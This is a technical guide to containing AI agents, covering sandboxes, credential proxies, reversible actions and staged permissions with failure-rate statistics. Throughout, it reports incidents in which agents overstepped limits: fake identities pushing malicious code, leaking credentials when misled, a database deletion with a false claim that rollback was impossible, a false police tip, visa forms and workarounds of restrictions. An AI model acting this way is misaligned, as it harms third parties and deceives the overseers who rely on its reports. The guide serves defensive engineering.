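Developers should therefore examine what an agent could do at each address on the list. For example, a code-hosting site lets an agent download a library, but it may also let the agent publish files, open accounts and write to strangers. In AISI's tests, an agent created fake identities on one such site and used them to press a volunteer to accept malicious code. OpenAI's *Agent internet access* recommends restricting both the domains an agent can reach and the methods it can use, which are types of request such as fetching a page or submitting a form. An agent that can only fetch pages cannot do most of these things, although it could still leak a little data in the addresses it requests. If the agent needs only one library, the developer can copy it into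 the sandbox and leave the site off the list.

### Keeping credentials outside

A credential is a password, key or token that proves the right to use a service. An agent can use an online service without seeing the credential if it sends its requests through a proxy outside the sandbox. The proxy checks that each request is going to an approved service, adds the credential, forwards the request and returns the reply. Docker uses a proxy of this kind in its sandboxes for agents, according to Docker's *Isolation layers*.

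An agent cannot leak a credential that never enters its sandbox, whatever instructions it receives. If the credential is inside, its safety depends on the agent never sending it out, and agents can be easy to mislead. In an internal exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher persuaded a colleague to give Claude Code, the company's coding agent, routine-looking instructions that included sending the colleague's cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 attempts. Anthropic's filters look for actions that the user did not ask for, but the user had asked for this one. Anthropic concluded that only restrictions on files and network access would have prevented the leak.

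Hiding a credential from the agent doesn't limit what the agent can do with the access it provides. If a proxy had attached PocketOS's broad access token to the agent's requests, the token would have stayed secret, but the agent could still have deleted the database. So the credential also needs narrow permissions and a short lifetime. Docker lets developers restrict each secret to particular websites and, optionally, to a single sandbox.

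Sometimes a key has to be inside the sandbox, for example to connect the sandbox to the service that controls it. The developer can then limit what the key allows, so that a thief could do little with it. OpenAI issues a key for this purpose that can only connect a computer to its agent service.

### Opening the network only during setup

A coding agent often needs software from the internet before it can start, but may need no connection afterwards. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, therefore splits each cloud task into two phases. First, a setup script with full internet access installs the software. The system then cuts off internet access, unless the user has chosen to allow it, and starts the agent. OpenAI says the system makes credentials available during setup and removes them before the agent starts. Microsoft describes a similar pattern for its virtual-machine sandbox.

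By default, the agent never has the internet connection or the credentials. The setup script has both, but it follows fixed steps that someone can read in advance. The remaining danger in setup is that the script downloads a malicious package, which could steal the credentials while the network is still open. The script should therefore have only the credentials it needs for the installation. It should also avoid saving them to a file, where the agent might find them later.

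The pattern is inconvenient when the agent discovers halfway through a task that it needs another library. It has to work without the library or fail. The developer can then add the library to the script and run the task again.

### Anthropic's three designs

In May 2026 Anthropic described how it isolates Claude in three products: Claude Code, Claude Cowork and claude.ai, the company's chat service, which can write and run code.

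| | claude.ai | Claude Code | Claude Cowork |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation | Temporary gVisor container on Anthropic's servers | Process sandbox on the user's computer | Virtual machine on the user's computer |
| Files the agent can change | Its own, which last for one session | The project folder | Folders that the user mounts |
| Reliance on the user | None | The user has to judge risky commands | The user chooses the folders |
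| Main drawback | No access to the user's files | A careless approval can lift the restrictions | Slower to start and harder to monitor |

Claude Code's users are mostly programmers, who can generally tell whether a command is dangerous. At first the agent could read files freely but had to ask before it changed a file, ran a command or used the network. Anthropic added the process sandbox after users began approving requests without much attention. The agent can now write to the project folder without asking, and it has no network access by default. A program outside the sandbox still decides whether to apply the restrictions to each command, so a hasty approval can let a command run without them.

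Anthropic did not think office workers should have to judge commands they cannot read, so it confined Cowork with a virtual machine, which does not depend on users approving commands. Originally, the program that runs the agent was also inside the virtual machine, and nothing outside could grant an exception. But when the virtual machine failed to start, Cowork did not work at all. Anthropic then moved that program outside and kept agent-written code inside. It says this made little difference to security.

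It also moved local connectors outside the virtual machine. These add-on programs link the agent to other software, such as a database on the same computer. The virtual machine does not restrict them, so a developer who uses connectors has to include everything they can do when estimating the worst case.

The temporary container is probably the best of the three to start with when testing a new agent. Few tests need anyone's real files, and a fresh container for each run removes whatever the last run left behind. Claude Code's design is a poor fit for overnight tests because it relies on a person to judge exceptions. A virtual machine makes sense when the agent may try to attack the sandbox.

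In all three products, the established components, including gVisor and the hypervisor, have been dependable. The proxy Anthropic wrote to enforce the allowlist was the part that failed. A developer with limited time for security review should therefore probably start with the custom parts.

### Activity that isolation hides

Many companies install security software that monitors each computer for signs of an attack. When corporate security teams evaluated Anthropic's Cowork, they found that this software could not monitor activity inside the virtual machine where the agent ran, because the barrier that contained the agent also kept the software out. Anthropic lets administrators retrieve records of the agent's activity afterwards, but acknowledges that this is not the same as live monitoring.

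Lost visibility can delay detection, which increases the largest possible loss. The agents in AISI's July tests took unsanctioned actions between the 25th and the 28th. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the tests as they ran, and found out on the 28th, when its general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system. It shut everything down within an hour of the alert.

A developer can recover much of the lost information by recording activity at the points it must pass through. The program that sends commands into the sandbox can log each command, and the proxy can log each connection. The NCSC recommends collecting both kinds of record in near real time and protecting them from alteration.

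Recording what happens inside the sandbox gives more detail but can slow the agent down. In some of METR's microVMs, each new program has to wait until the system has recorded its start. On half a processor, a loop that started one program after another started about 35 a second with recording and 410 without it. With 64 such loops running at once, recording made no difference to the speed, so the slowdown depends heavily on the type of work.

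### Matching the sandbox to the test

AISI's sandboxing guidelines rate isolation separately on three axes: tooling (which tools the model has and whether it can run code), host (how well the sandbox prevents the model from escaping into the host computer or damaging it), and network (which outside systems the model can contact). The person with overall responsibility for a test and its technical lead decide together, case by case, how much protection the test needs on each axis.

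Rating the axes separately helps because different tests carry different risks. A multiple-choice exam requires no tools, so the other two axes hardly matter. A test of whether an agent can break out of a sandbox needs the strongest host isolation, and AISI provides virtual machines for high-risk work like this. A test of online research may need only a container but has to allow some network access, so most of the effort should go into the allowlist.

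By this scheme, AISI's July tests had strong isolation on the host axis but almost none on the network axis. AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and it says it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. Staff must now justify internet access for each test. AISI also says that containment should hold even if the model tests its boundaries.

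### A worked configuration

Suppose a company wants to find out whether a new coding agent can fix 40 known bugs in its billing software. The agent has to read and change the code and run it against invented customer records. It does not need the internet once the right libraries are in place. The company might set up the test like this:

| | Permitted | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation | A new microVM for each bug, with administrator rights inside it | Access to the host and to other runs |
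| Files | Reading and changing a copy of the code and the invented records | The original code, real customer records and all other company files |
| Network | Downloading listed libraries during setup | All connections after setup, and the model provider's web search |
| Credentials | None inside the microVM | The key for the AI model, which stays on a separate machine |
| Time and money | One hour, $5 of model use and $1 of computing for each bug | Anything beyond those limits |
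| Output | One file of proposed code changes | Installing the changes in the live software |

The company copies its code into the microVM only after the network has closed, so a malicious library cannot send the code anywhere during setup. When the agent finishes, a program outside the microVM collects the proposed changes and deletes the microVM. The program then applies the changes in a fresh microVM with the same restrictions, runs the company's checks and records whether the agent fixed the bug.

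If the agent destroys everything it can reach in every run, the company loses 40 × $6 = $240 and has to repeat the test. The model's provider also sees any code the agent reads, because the model processes it. If the company cannot accept that, it has to run the model on its own computers.

A harmful change hidden in the agent's output would do no damage during the test, since the changes run only in another microVM. If someone later installed the agent's changes in the live billing software without noticing the harmful one, the loss could be far larger, so the company should delete them all once it has the scores.

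The $240 figure is also correct only if the agent does not escape the microVM. If it escaped, it would control the host, so the company should use a host with no other data on it, behind a separate firewall that blocks internet access. The agent would then also have to get through the firewall to reach anything else, and if it did, nothing in this configuration would limit the loss.

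## Allowing only actions that can be undone

If an agent wrecks a disposable microVM, the developer can delete the microVM and start another. But many agents have to change things that outlast the run, such as a shared folder or an account on an outside service. Developers can limit the damage to these by allowing only actions that can be undone.

### What makes an action reversible

To decide whether an action is reversible, a developer has to know which state someone can restore, who can do it, how soon they must act and what it will cost. Suppose an agent deletes a table of invented customer records from a test database. A database administrator can restore the table as it stood in last night's backup, which takes an hour and costs $200 in staff time. The company keeps each backup for seven days, so after a week the deletion is irreversible.

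While the deletion is still reversible, the loss depends on how long the table is missing:

loss = harm per hour × (detection delay + time to undo) + cost of undoing

Suppose the table cost $20,000 to build, and the team loses $100 for every working hour without it. If someone notices the deletion after five hours, the company loses $100 × 6 + $200 = $800. If the agent deletes the table at the start of a ten-day holiday, the backup expires before anyone notices, and the company has to spend $20,000 on a new table. A recovery period therefore has to be longer than the longest time a mistake could plausibly go unnoticed.

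The hardest part of judging whether an action can be undone is establishing which state matters, because an action can affect people and systems beyond the system it changes directly. The table below shows what someone can restore after some common actions and what stays changed.

| Action | What someone can restore | What stays changed |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a file | Nothing needs restoring | The agent has the contents and could pass them on |
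| Editing a versioned file | Any saved version, usually in seconds | Anything people or programs did with the faulty version |
| Deleting with a backup | The contents as of the last backup, until it expires | Later changes are lost |
| Deleting without a backup | Nothing, short of rebuilding | The whole loss |
| Paying | The money, if the recipient or payment company agrees | Fees, delay and any goods already used |
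| Sending a message | On some services, the recipient's copy | Whatever the recipient has read or done |
| Publishing | The earlier page | Other people's copies, and what readers learned |
| Disclosing a secret | Security, if the owner can replace the secret | Whatever anyone did with it first |

Developers can normally treat only three kinds of action as reversible: reading, if the agent cannot send the contents anywhere, editing a versioned file, and deleting data that has a recent backup. Reversing a payment depends on someone else's cooperation, so a developer estimating the worst case should assume the money is gone. Whether a leak can be repaired depends on the secret, since a company can replace a leaked password in minutes but cannot replace a patient's medical history.

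### How to build in an undo

The simplest method is to give the agent read-only access, so that it cannot make changes that need undoing. This suits agents that search or analyse, but an agent that repairs software needs write access.

Such an agent can prepare a change as a draft that has no outside effect, such as an unsent email or a proposed code edit. A separate program then shows a person exactly what would happen, including the recipient or the files affected. If the person approves, the program carries out the change with a credential the agent doesn't have. The program has to lock the draft before the review, or the agent could alter it after the person has read it. Drafts prevent mistakes only as long as reviewers keep reading them.

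Snapshots let the agent act without waiting for a person. The system saves its current state, lets the agent work, and then keeps the result or rolls back to the saved copy. Rolling back also erases any changes others made in the meantime, so snapshots work best when only the agent is changing the system. The agent must not be able to delete the snapshots. PocketOS lost its backups along with its database because both were on the same volume.

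Delayed execution suits actions that nobody can reverse. The system queues the action, waits a set time and carries it out unless someone cancels. This protects only against faults that a person or program catches during the delay. Gmail, for example, lets users delay outgoing email by up to 30 seconds, which is long enough for a writer who spots a mistake right after pressing "send" but of little use for an agent working overnight.

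A recovery period allows deletions to be undone. When the agent deletes a file, the system hides the file but keeps its contents for, say, 30 days before erasing them. The agent needs permission to delete files but not to erase their contents permanently. This uses extra storage, and it is unsuitable when the purpose of the deletion is to destroy the data, for example after a customer asks a company to erase their records.

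Some tasks span several services that no single snapshot covers. *Sagas* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) proposes a method for long database jobs that also works here. The designer splits the job into steps and pairs each step with a compensating transaction, an action that cancels its effect. If a step fails, the system runs the compensating transactions for the completed steps in reverse order. For example, if an agent books a flight and then a hotel but finds no rental car, the system cancels the hotel and then the flight. Compensation often restores only something close to the original state, since the traveller may still owe a cancellation fee. A cancellation can also fail, and the system then has to retry it or call a person.

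### GoEX and what followed it

Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) described GoEX, an early system that combines undo with what they call damage confinement. It carries out actions generated by a language model. The usual safeguard at the time was for a person to check the model's code before it ran. Patil and colleagues argue that people often find it easier to judge a result than the code that would produce it, so GoEX acts first and lets the user undo the action. They admit that this order is not always best, and that checking the process might be preferable for an audit report.

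GoEX handles databases, files and requests to online services. It offers two ways to undo database changes, called reversal and versioning. In reversal, the model generates an operation together with a second operation meant to cancel it. Other users can keep working in the meantime, but the cancelling operation may be wrong. Versioning relies on database transactions, which keep a group of changes provisional until the user commits them or rolls them back. This guarantees the undo but slows the database down, and other users may have to wait. For files, versioning uses Git, a program that records successive versions of a folder. Git can't restore anything outside that folder, so GoEX restricts the agent to it.

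GoEX can test a reversal before relying on it. Copying a whole database would use a lot of resources, so the model generates a miniature one. GoEX then runs the operation and its reversal on the miniature in an isolated container and reports the outcome to the user. The main weakness is that the same model produces the operation, the reversal and the test. If the model misses a second table that the operation also changes, it will probably leave that table out of the miniature too, and the test will pass.

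For online services, GoEX keeps a table of actions and their reversals. If an action is missing from the table, the model proposes a reversal, and GoEX records whether it worked. Patil and colleagues write, "we allow the LLM to be wrong at most once". Allowing one error is reasonable when the result is a misplaced calendar entry, but not when it could damage a production database. For applications that need a guarantee, they suggest that developers fill in the table themselves and restrict the model to the actions in it.

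When an action can't be undone, such as sending an email, GoEX limits what the agent can access. For example, a user can let the agent read messages but not send them. GoEX also searches each request for the names of services and gives the agent only the credentials that the request seems to need. If the request is to send a Slack message, the agent gets the Slack key but not the bank's. This matching is crude, and would presumably also provide the bank's key if the request mentioned the bank only to rule it out. The paper describes a working design but reports no measurements of how often the model's reversals succeed.

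Later systems have adopted parts of this design. *SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) applies compensating transactions to groups of agents that plan a task together. *STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) uses a team of agents to repair faults in cloud software. If an attempted repair makes things worse, an undo agent restores the earlier state before the others try again. Chen and colleagues found that the ability to undo raised the share of faults the team repaired, so it can make an agent more useful as well as safer.

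Since September 2025, the commercial coding agent Claude Code has saved checkpoints as it works, so that a user can return to an earlier version of the code. The checkpoints cover the agent's direct edits but not changes made by the commands it runs. They can't restore a folder deleted by a command, for example, which is probably the change a user would most want to reverse. Anthropic recommends using version control as well.

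*Agentao* (2026) describes a program for running agents that puts more weight on deciding beforehand which actions to allow. It judges each action by the scope of the task, the type of operation and the possible side effects, and refuses when it is unclear whether the agent has authority. It also records proposed actions, permission decisions and changes of state, which would help someone work out later what to undo.

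### Experiments on learning what is reversible

Researchers in reinforcement learning had already asked whether a system could learn which actions are reversible. A robot that learns by trial and error has to be reset after each attempt, and a person has to do this if the robot has fallen over or dropped an object out of reach.

*Leave No Trace* (Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues, 2017) describes a system that trains two policies, or learned rules for choosing actions, together. The forward policy attempts the task, and the reset policy tries to return to the starting state. As it practises, the reset policy also learns to estimate how likely it is to get back from any state. The system checks this estimate before each forward action. If the estimate is below a threshold, the system cancels the action and hands control to the reset policy. Because the estimates can be wrong, the system trains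 several estimators and can use the most pessimistic one.

In simulated tasks, including one where a running robot could fall off a cliff, this method greatly reduced manual resets and led to fewer irreversible states, but did not eliminate them. The estimates start out poor and improve with experience, so the robot has to make some mistakes before it learns to avoid them.

In *There Is No Turning Back* (2021), Grinsztajn, Ferret and colleagues estimated reversibility without a reset policy. They trained a neural network on pairs of observations from the same run to predict which came first. If a door is open in one observation and closed in the other, the network can't predict the order, because doors often open and close. If a vase is whole in one and broken in the other, the network can predict that the whole vase came first. So when the network predicts the order with high confidence,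 the change between the two observations is probably irreversible.

They then used the network to block or penalise actions that it rated irreversible. In a simulated task of balancing a pole on a cart, blocking these actions kept the pole upright even when the system chose at random among the rest. In Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player who pushes a box into a corner can never get it out, the penalty helped the system learn faster.

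The method can miss effects that the observations don't include. If an agent sends an email and then deletes its own copy, the mailbox looks the same before and after, so a network trained on views of the mailbox would rate the two actions as reversible. Both experiments also took place in simulation, where breaking a vase does no real harm. An agent that works with real customers can't safely learn which messages are irreversible by sending a few thousand of them.

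### The Replit deletion

The accident at Replit in July 2025 shows the value of a working undo mechanism outside the agent. The agent told Lemkin that a rollback would not work, but he tried one anyway and recovered his records, which were the most important state to restore. If he had believed the agent, he might have rebuilt the database by hand.

Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, wrote that the deletion should never have been possible. He announced the separate databases and pointed out that users could already restore a whole project from a backup with one click. Replit was also working on a mode in which the agent could discuss plans but not change code, which would make Lemkin's code freeze enforceable.

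Separating the databases reduces the need for the rollback but does not replace it. A user can still approve a destructive change when publishing an app, and only the backup can then undo it. A rollback also restores only what is in the database. If the agent had emailed the executives in the database instead of deleting their records, Lemkin could not have recalled the emails by rolling back the database.

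### The false homicide tip

A year later, an Anthropic model sent police a false murder tip, which no rollback of its own systems could reverse. Claude Haiku 4.5 was generating example tasks for randomly selected web pages and then performing them. On July 18, 2026, it submitted the tip through a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. According to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), the model wrote, "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area", and asked the police to get in touch. *Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police* (Stan, 2026) reported that the model left no name or contact details.

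According to ABC News, the model's instructions prohibited logging in, opening accounts, buying anything, entering personal data and making destructive submissions. They did not prohibit submitting forms. Submitting a tip form is not destructive in the ordinary sense, because it only adds a record to a database, so a developer who checked only whether the model could delete or overwrite something would have allowed it.

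Under the four questions about reversibility, submitting a form on somebody else's website should instead count as irreversible unless the owner has agreed to the test. In this case, the police could delete the record, but that would not give detectives back any time they had spent on it or clear anyone who had come under suspicion. Only the police could delete it, and they did not know it was false. Anthropic found the submission on September 28, 72 days after it was made, and told the police on October 7.

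The harm was small because the police system marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to investigators. ABC News reported that officials did not explain why. Anthropic did not control that filter, so a developer could not have counted on it when estimating the worst case.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) disclosed the tip on October 9 along with other cases. Anthropic sorts the cases into four categories: running commands on a server through a software flaw, submitting sensitive forms, accessing data that required a token or a fee, and bypassing limits in a web tool. It says the cases it has found had minimal real-world impact, and considers them much less severe than the break-ins during cybersecurity tests that it reported earlier.

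The other forms included 20 applications for US visas. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026) dates one to May and 19 to August, and says the government had not processed any when they were discovered. Detecting the May application earlier might have prevented the rest. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) says that in an incident on a government website, Claude submitted forms when it should have stopped before submitting them. The draft method has the agent stop before submission, but it works only if the agent cannot submit.

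Anthropic attributes most of the cases to what it calls persistence, in which Claude works around a restriction when it cannot complete a task as given. Fortune reports that the company is changing its training to make this less likely. *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), a Korean summary of the report, says the company has also turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it has confirmed its security and monitoring measures. The summary adds that Anthropic believes clearer statements of the target, the permitted actions and the network boundary might have prevented some of the failures. But users give agents ambiguous tasks every day, so the company does not want to rely on clear wording alone.

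Cutting off the internet makes some tests less realistic, but it was probably the right first step. Anthropic had gone more than two months without noticing a submission, so any attempt to undo it that depended on quick detection would have failed. A narrower rule could later let agents fetch pages but not submit anything, and tests that need real forms could use copies on Anthropic's own servers.

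### Who should classify an action

The agent is a poor choice to judge whether an action can be undone. Replit's agent said a recoverable deletion was permanent, and Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a tip that nobody outside the police could withdraw. An agent trying to finish a task also has an incentive to class a doubtful action as harmless.

The people who maintain a tool usually know best what it changes, but they may not know how a particular company uses it. A database engineer can confirm that the company can restore a deleted row, but only the billing team may know that deleting the row cancels a customer's subscription. The agent's developer should therefore ask both groups which actions can be undone, and keep the resulting list where the agent cannot edit it. For actions on an outside service, the list should also name a contact at that service, because undoing such an action starts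 with telling the owner. Stan reported that US officials said after the October disclosures that AI companies must notify affected parties.

The list of reversible actions has to specify each action's details as well as its name. Deleting a file can be undone in a versioned folder but may be permanent in another. Patil and colleagues similarly note that deleting a Slack message reverses sending it, but a deletion command that takes the number of messages as an argument can remove more than one. The system should treat any action missing from the list as irreversible and either refuse it or hold it as a draft.

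A list of which actions can be undone is almost useless when the agent has a general command line, because one command can do nearly anything. Instead of classifying each command, the developer can run all commands in a disposable copy of the environment and require approval to transfer results out of it.

A separate AI model can help with cases that no list anticipates. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a classifier that can block a flagged action before it runs and alert a person. A classifier might have recognised that a murder tip was sensitive even though the instructions didn't mention forms. It can also miss things, so it works better alongside a fixed list than in place of one.

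Whoever classifies an action as reversible should have someone test this by performing the action on realistic data, undoing it, and comparing the result with the original state. The tester should be the person who would have to undo the action in practice, using the access they would really have. A backup is weak evidence that a deletion can be undone if nobody has restored data from it.

### Why reversible steps can add up to a lasting effect

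Even if every action is classified correctly, someone may not be able to undo a whole run. One reason is that recovery systems store a limited amount. Suppose a document service keeps the last 100 versions of each file, and an agent can make edits at the refund agent's rate, 10 in a burst and then 2 a minute. Someone can reverse any single edit, but after 45 minutes the agent could have made 100 edits, and the service would no longer have the original.

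Undoing an action doesn't undo what other people and programs have already done with its result. Patil and colleagues warn that when feedback is slow, a system may make further changes that build on an error. For example, if an agent puts a wrong price in a versioned file, a colleague can correct the file in seconds, but if another program has already used that price to send 5,000 invoices overnight, the invoices will still be wrong.

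Undoing a change can also give the wrong result if someone has made another change since. Suppose an agent adds $10 to a $20 price, and a colleague then doubles every price, raising this one to $60. Undoing the agent's change by subtracting $10 leaves the price at $50, but without the agent it would have been $40. Subtracting $10 works only if nobody has changed the price since, or if the two changes give the same result in either order. Mathematicians call such operations commutative, and Patil and colleagues suggest that services should state which of their operations are commutative.

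Steps that are harmless on their own can also combine to cause harm that can't be undone. An agent may be allowed to read a customer's file and edit a shared document. If it copies the file into the document, a colleague can restore the earlier version, but everyone who opened the document in the meantime has seen the customer's details. Similarly, an agent could shorten the recovery period for deleted files from 30 days to one and then delete a folder. Anyone could reverse both changes at first, but after a day the folder could no longer be recovered.

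A developer can deal with most of these problems by making the whole run reversible instead of each step. The system takes a checkpoint before the agent starts and keeps it where the agent can't change it until people have had time to find faults. It also prevents other people and programs from using the agent's results until someone has checked and committed them. Patil and colleagues apply the same idea by grouping actions between commits, and they would let users require that a task either finish completely or leave everything as it was.

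However, nobody can use the agent's work until it is committed, and a longer run leaves more for the reviewer to check. A team might commit every hour to keep each batch small enough to read, but it should keep the older checkpoints, because a fault that a reviewer misses may not show up until several batches later.

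## Granting permissions in stages

If a person has to check every batch before anyone can use it, the agent can work only as fast as its reviewers. Most developers will eventually want to let the agent act directly, at least in small matters. They can do this in stages, widening its permissions as it passes each test.

### A ladder for one agent

The refund agent could start with a payment service that moves no money and work up to refunds of thousands of dollars. The figures in the table below are invented. Each run handles one customer's case, and the agent keeps its earlier permissions at each new stage.

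| Step | Test for entry | Worst case that remains | What sends the agent back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Simulated tools, with invented customers and money | Staff have checked the sandbox | $6 of computing a run | An escape from the sandbox, which stops all runs |
| 2. Read-only access to the customer's real record | 300 clean simulated runs | Disclosure of one customer's details a run | An attempt to open an unrelated record |
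| 3. Draft refunds, which a person approves | 300 clean read-only runs | $100 a run, if the reviewer approves everything | A draft that would pay the wrong person |
| 4. Reversible writes, such as changing a delivery date | 300 clean drafts, and staff have practised undoing the changes | $100 a run, plus $200 to restore the order | A change that staff cannot undo |
| 5. Refunds without approval, up to $100 a run | 300 clean runs with reversible writes | $100 a run and $5,000 a day, plus $200 for each order to restore | A wrong payment, or an attempt to exceed the cap |
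| 6. Refunds without approval, up to $10,000 a run | 30,000 clean runs at step 5 | $10,000 a run and $50,000 a day, plus $200 for each order to restore | A wrong payment, or an attempt to exceed the cap |

The $100 cap has to be in force from step 3, because a reviewer who stops reading the drafts won't catch a bad refund. Drafting refunds for approval is still safer than issuing them without it, since the agent can't pay out faster than the reviewer approves.

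This order would not suit every organization. A hospital might let an agent edit a versioned staff rota, where mistakes can be reversed, before letting it read any patient records, because nobody can undo the leak of a medical history.

The company has to define a failure before it starts counting clean runs. Here, a failure is any run in which the agent does something listed in the last column, or is stopped by a control when it tries. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), a test of four coding agents, shows why blocked attempts have to count. A program that screened for destructive requests blocked some in 5 of 90 steps. One agent made the same forbidden request seven times, with every credential it tried. The request never got through, so a log that recorded only damage would have shown no failures. In 60 runs with neutral instructions and no screening, agents took a forbidden action four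 times.

After a failure, the agent should go back at least one step and start a new count once someone has found the cause. If a control also failed, the agent should return to simulated tools until staff have repaired and tested the control. A program can demote the agent automatically because a mistaken demotion only causes delay, but a person should decide on promotions because a mistaken one exposes the company to a larger loss.

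Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an automatic demotion of this kind. In auto mode, a classifier reviews the coding agent's actions so that the user doesn't have to. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, control returns to the user. If there is no user to ask, the run ends.

### How much a clean record shows

If an agent fails in a fraction *p* of its runs and the runs are independent, the chance of *n* clean runs in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. An agent with a 1% failure rate would get through 300 runs without a failure only about 5% of the time, and one with a higher rate would do so less often. Statisticians therefore call 1% the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after 300 clean runs.

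After *n* runs without a failure, the bound is the value of *p* for which (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. Since ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − *p*) is about −*p* for small *p*, the bound is about 3/*n*. A developer who always uses this rule will set the bound too low at most one time in twenty. That is weaker than a 95% probability that this particular agent fails less than 1% of the time, which would also depend on how reliable the agent seemed beforehand.

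Multiplying the bound by the cap gives a limit on the expected loss. After 300 clean runs at a $100 cap, the expected loss is at most 1% of $100, or $1 a run. If the company then raises the cap to $10,000, the limit rises to $100 a run. To get it back to $1, the company must lower the bound to 0.01%, which takes 30,000 clean runs. At 100 cases a day, the first 300 runs take three days and the 30,000 take about ten months.

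The company could also raise the cap in proportion to the total number of clean runs, allowing refunds of up to $200 after 600 runs and $1,000 after 3,000. It would still need 30,000 clean runs to reach $10,000, but the agent could handle larger refunds along the way. This works only if the agent is no more likely to fail on a large refund than on a small one.

A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*. One failure in 300 runs gives a bound of 1.6%, and the agent would need about 475 runs in total, with no second failure, to bring it back to 1%. This calculation applies only if the developer leaves the agent unchanged, because fixing the fault would make it a different system from the one tested in the earlier runs.

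If the possible loss is unlimited, no number of clean runs can put a useful limit on the risk, so sending email to the whole mailing list is not one of the steps. The agent has no record at a step when it makes its first run there, so the company should raise the cap to $10,000 only if it could bear to lose $10,000 on that run.

### From past runs to future ones

A company deciding whether to keep an agent running for another month may care less about the failure rate than about the chance of any failure that month. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, worked out how to estimate that chance for driverless vehicles. They did this because the failure rate is hard to establish. By the 3/*n* rule, testers would need 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that driverless cars cause no more deaths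 per mile than the average US driver.

Bishop and colleagues' method begins with a probability *P* that the system has no dangerous fault, based on how its makers built and checked it. If there is a fault, nobody knows how often it causes failures, so they assume the frequency that gives the most pessimistic forecast. That frequency is neither very high nor very low, because a fault that often caused failures would probably have shown up already, and a very rare one would probably stay hidden in the next period too.

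Let *T* be the number of clean runs so far and *kT* the number of runs ahead. Let *x* be the chance that a faulty system would have got through the first *T* runs without failing. The chance of no failure in the next *kT* runs is then at least the smallest value, over all *x* between 0 and 1, of

(*P* + (1 − *P*)*x*ᵏ⁺¹) / (*P* + (1 − *P*)*x*)

With *P* = 0.9 and *k* = 5, the smallest value is 0.94, at an *x* of about 0.7. So 300 clean runs would give 94% confidence that the next 1,500 would also be clean. Bishop and colleagues use the term "confidence horizon" for the amount of future operation that meets the required confidence.

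The number of future runs a developer can be confident about depends heavily on *P*, the developer's initial confidence that the agent has no dangerous fault. After 300 clean runs, a developer who started out 92% sure can be 95% confident that the next 1,500 will also be clean. One who started out 50% sure can be that confident about only the next 60, and one who started out 7% sure about only the next 12.

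It would be hard to justify 92% for an AI agent. Bishop and colleagues do not expect it for self-driving cars on public roads either, because these rely on machine learning. Instead, they rely on confidence that such a car's failure rate is too low to matter during its first period of operation. They think a simple safety monitor, such as one that brakes when an obstacle is too close, could plausibly have no faults. The closest equivalent for the refund agent is the program that enforces the cap.

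The horizon is a number of runs, so a growing fleet uses it up faster. If one copy of an agent makes 300 runs a month, 1,500 runs last five months, but ten copies use them up in two weeks. In one of the paper's examples, a company tests five vehicles for two years and then adds ten a month, which cuts the horizon to 10 months. Adding only three a month for the first year keeps it from falling below 15.4 months.

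Under this method, a single failure removes all confidence, because it proves the system has a fault. Bishop and colleagues think this is reasonable early on, when a safe system should have no accidents. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) extends this conservative approach to records with a few failures.

### When the record stops applying

The 3/*n* rule assumes that each run is a new test. If the company runs ten invented cases 30 times each, the 300 runs may amount to little more than ten tests, because the agent will often do much the same thing each time. *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) reports experiments on expiring permissions with no violations in 85 runs of 17 scenarios, but does not count the repeats as independent. The upper bound on the violation rate is 16% when only the 17 scenarios are counted, compared with 3.5% for all 85 runs.

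The company can largely solve this problem by counting each distinct case once and drawing cases at random from real requests. It should also spread them over time, since 300 cases from one quiet week would not include the rush of returns after a holiday. If some runs have failed, it can estimate the uncertainty by repeatedly drawing random samples of whole tasks, which keeps all of each task's runs together. *AgentS4D* (2026), a benchmark of agents' risky behaviour, uses this method. It doesn't help when no runs have failed, because every sample would also contain no failures.

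A new version of the model is harder to deal with because it may behave differently from the one whose track record the developer has. AISI's judgement about open internet access became outdated for this reason. Developers also can't assume that a newer model is safer. Anthropic says that its more capable models make fewer mistakes but are better at finding unexpected routes to a goal, often around restrictions that nobody thought to write down.

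The cautious response is to discard the record and send the new version back to simulated tools. But the old record may still count as evidence if there is good reason to think that the change did no harm. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) calculates how much evidence carries over when a driverless vehicle moves from winter to summer conditions. It assumes 90% confidence that summer is no more dangerous, and 80% initial confidence that the failure rate is very low in each season. A thousand winter scenarios without a failure could then replace about 120 summer ones, and adding more winter evidence eventually made almost no difference. The vehicle stayed the same, so this ratio doesn't transfer directly to a new model.

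For most agents, building a new track record is probably easier than arguing about whether the old one still applies. The company can run simulations in parallel overnight. The new version can also draft refunds for real cases while the old one still handles them, so staff can compare the two. The company should record the model version, system prompt and tools for every run, or it may not notice that one of them has changed.

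The most serious doubt is whether an agent that behaves well under tight limits will also behave well under loose ones. Summer Yue's agent worked for weeks in a test inbox before it deleted her real one. An agent with a $100 cap never has to decide whether a business customer is owed $8,000, and fraudsters have little reason to target it. An agent may also behave well because it recognises that it is being tested.

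The best reply is to let the agent attempt the larger task while the tight limit still applies. At step 5, for example, it could draft refunds of up to $10,000 for real business customers, and a person could check and pay them. The company would see how the agent handles large sums before letting it pay them out. The company should change only one limit at a time, so that if the agent's behaviour changes, staff know which limit to investigate.

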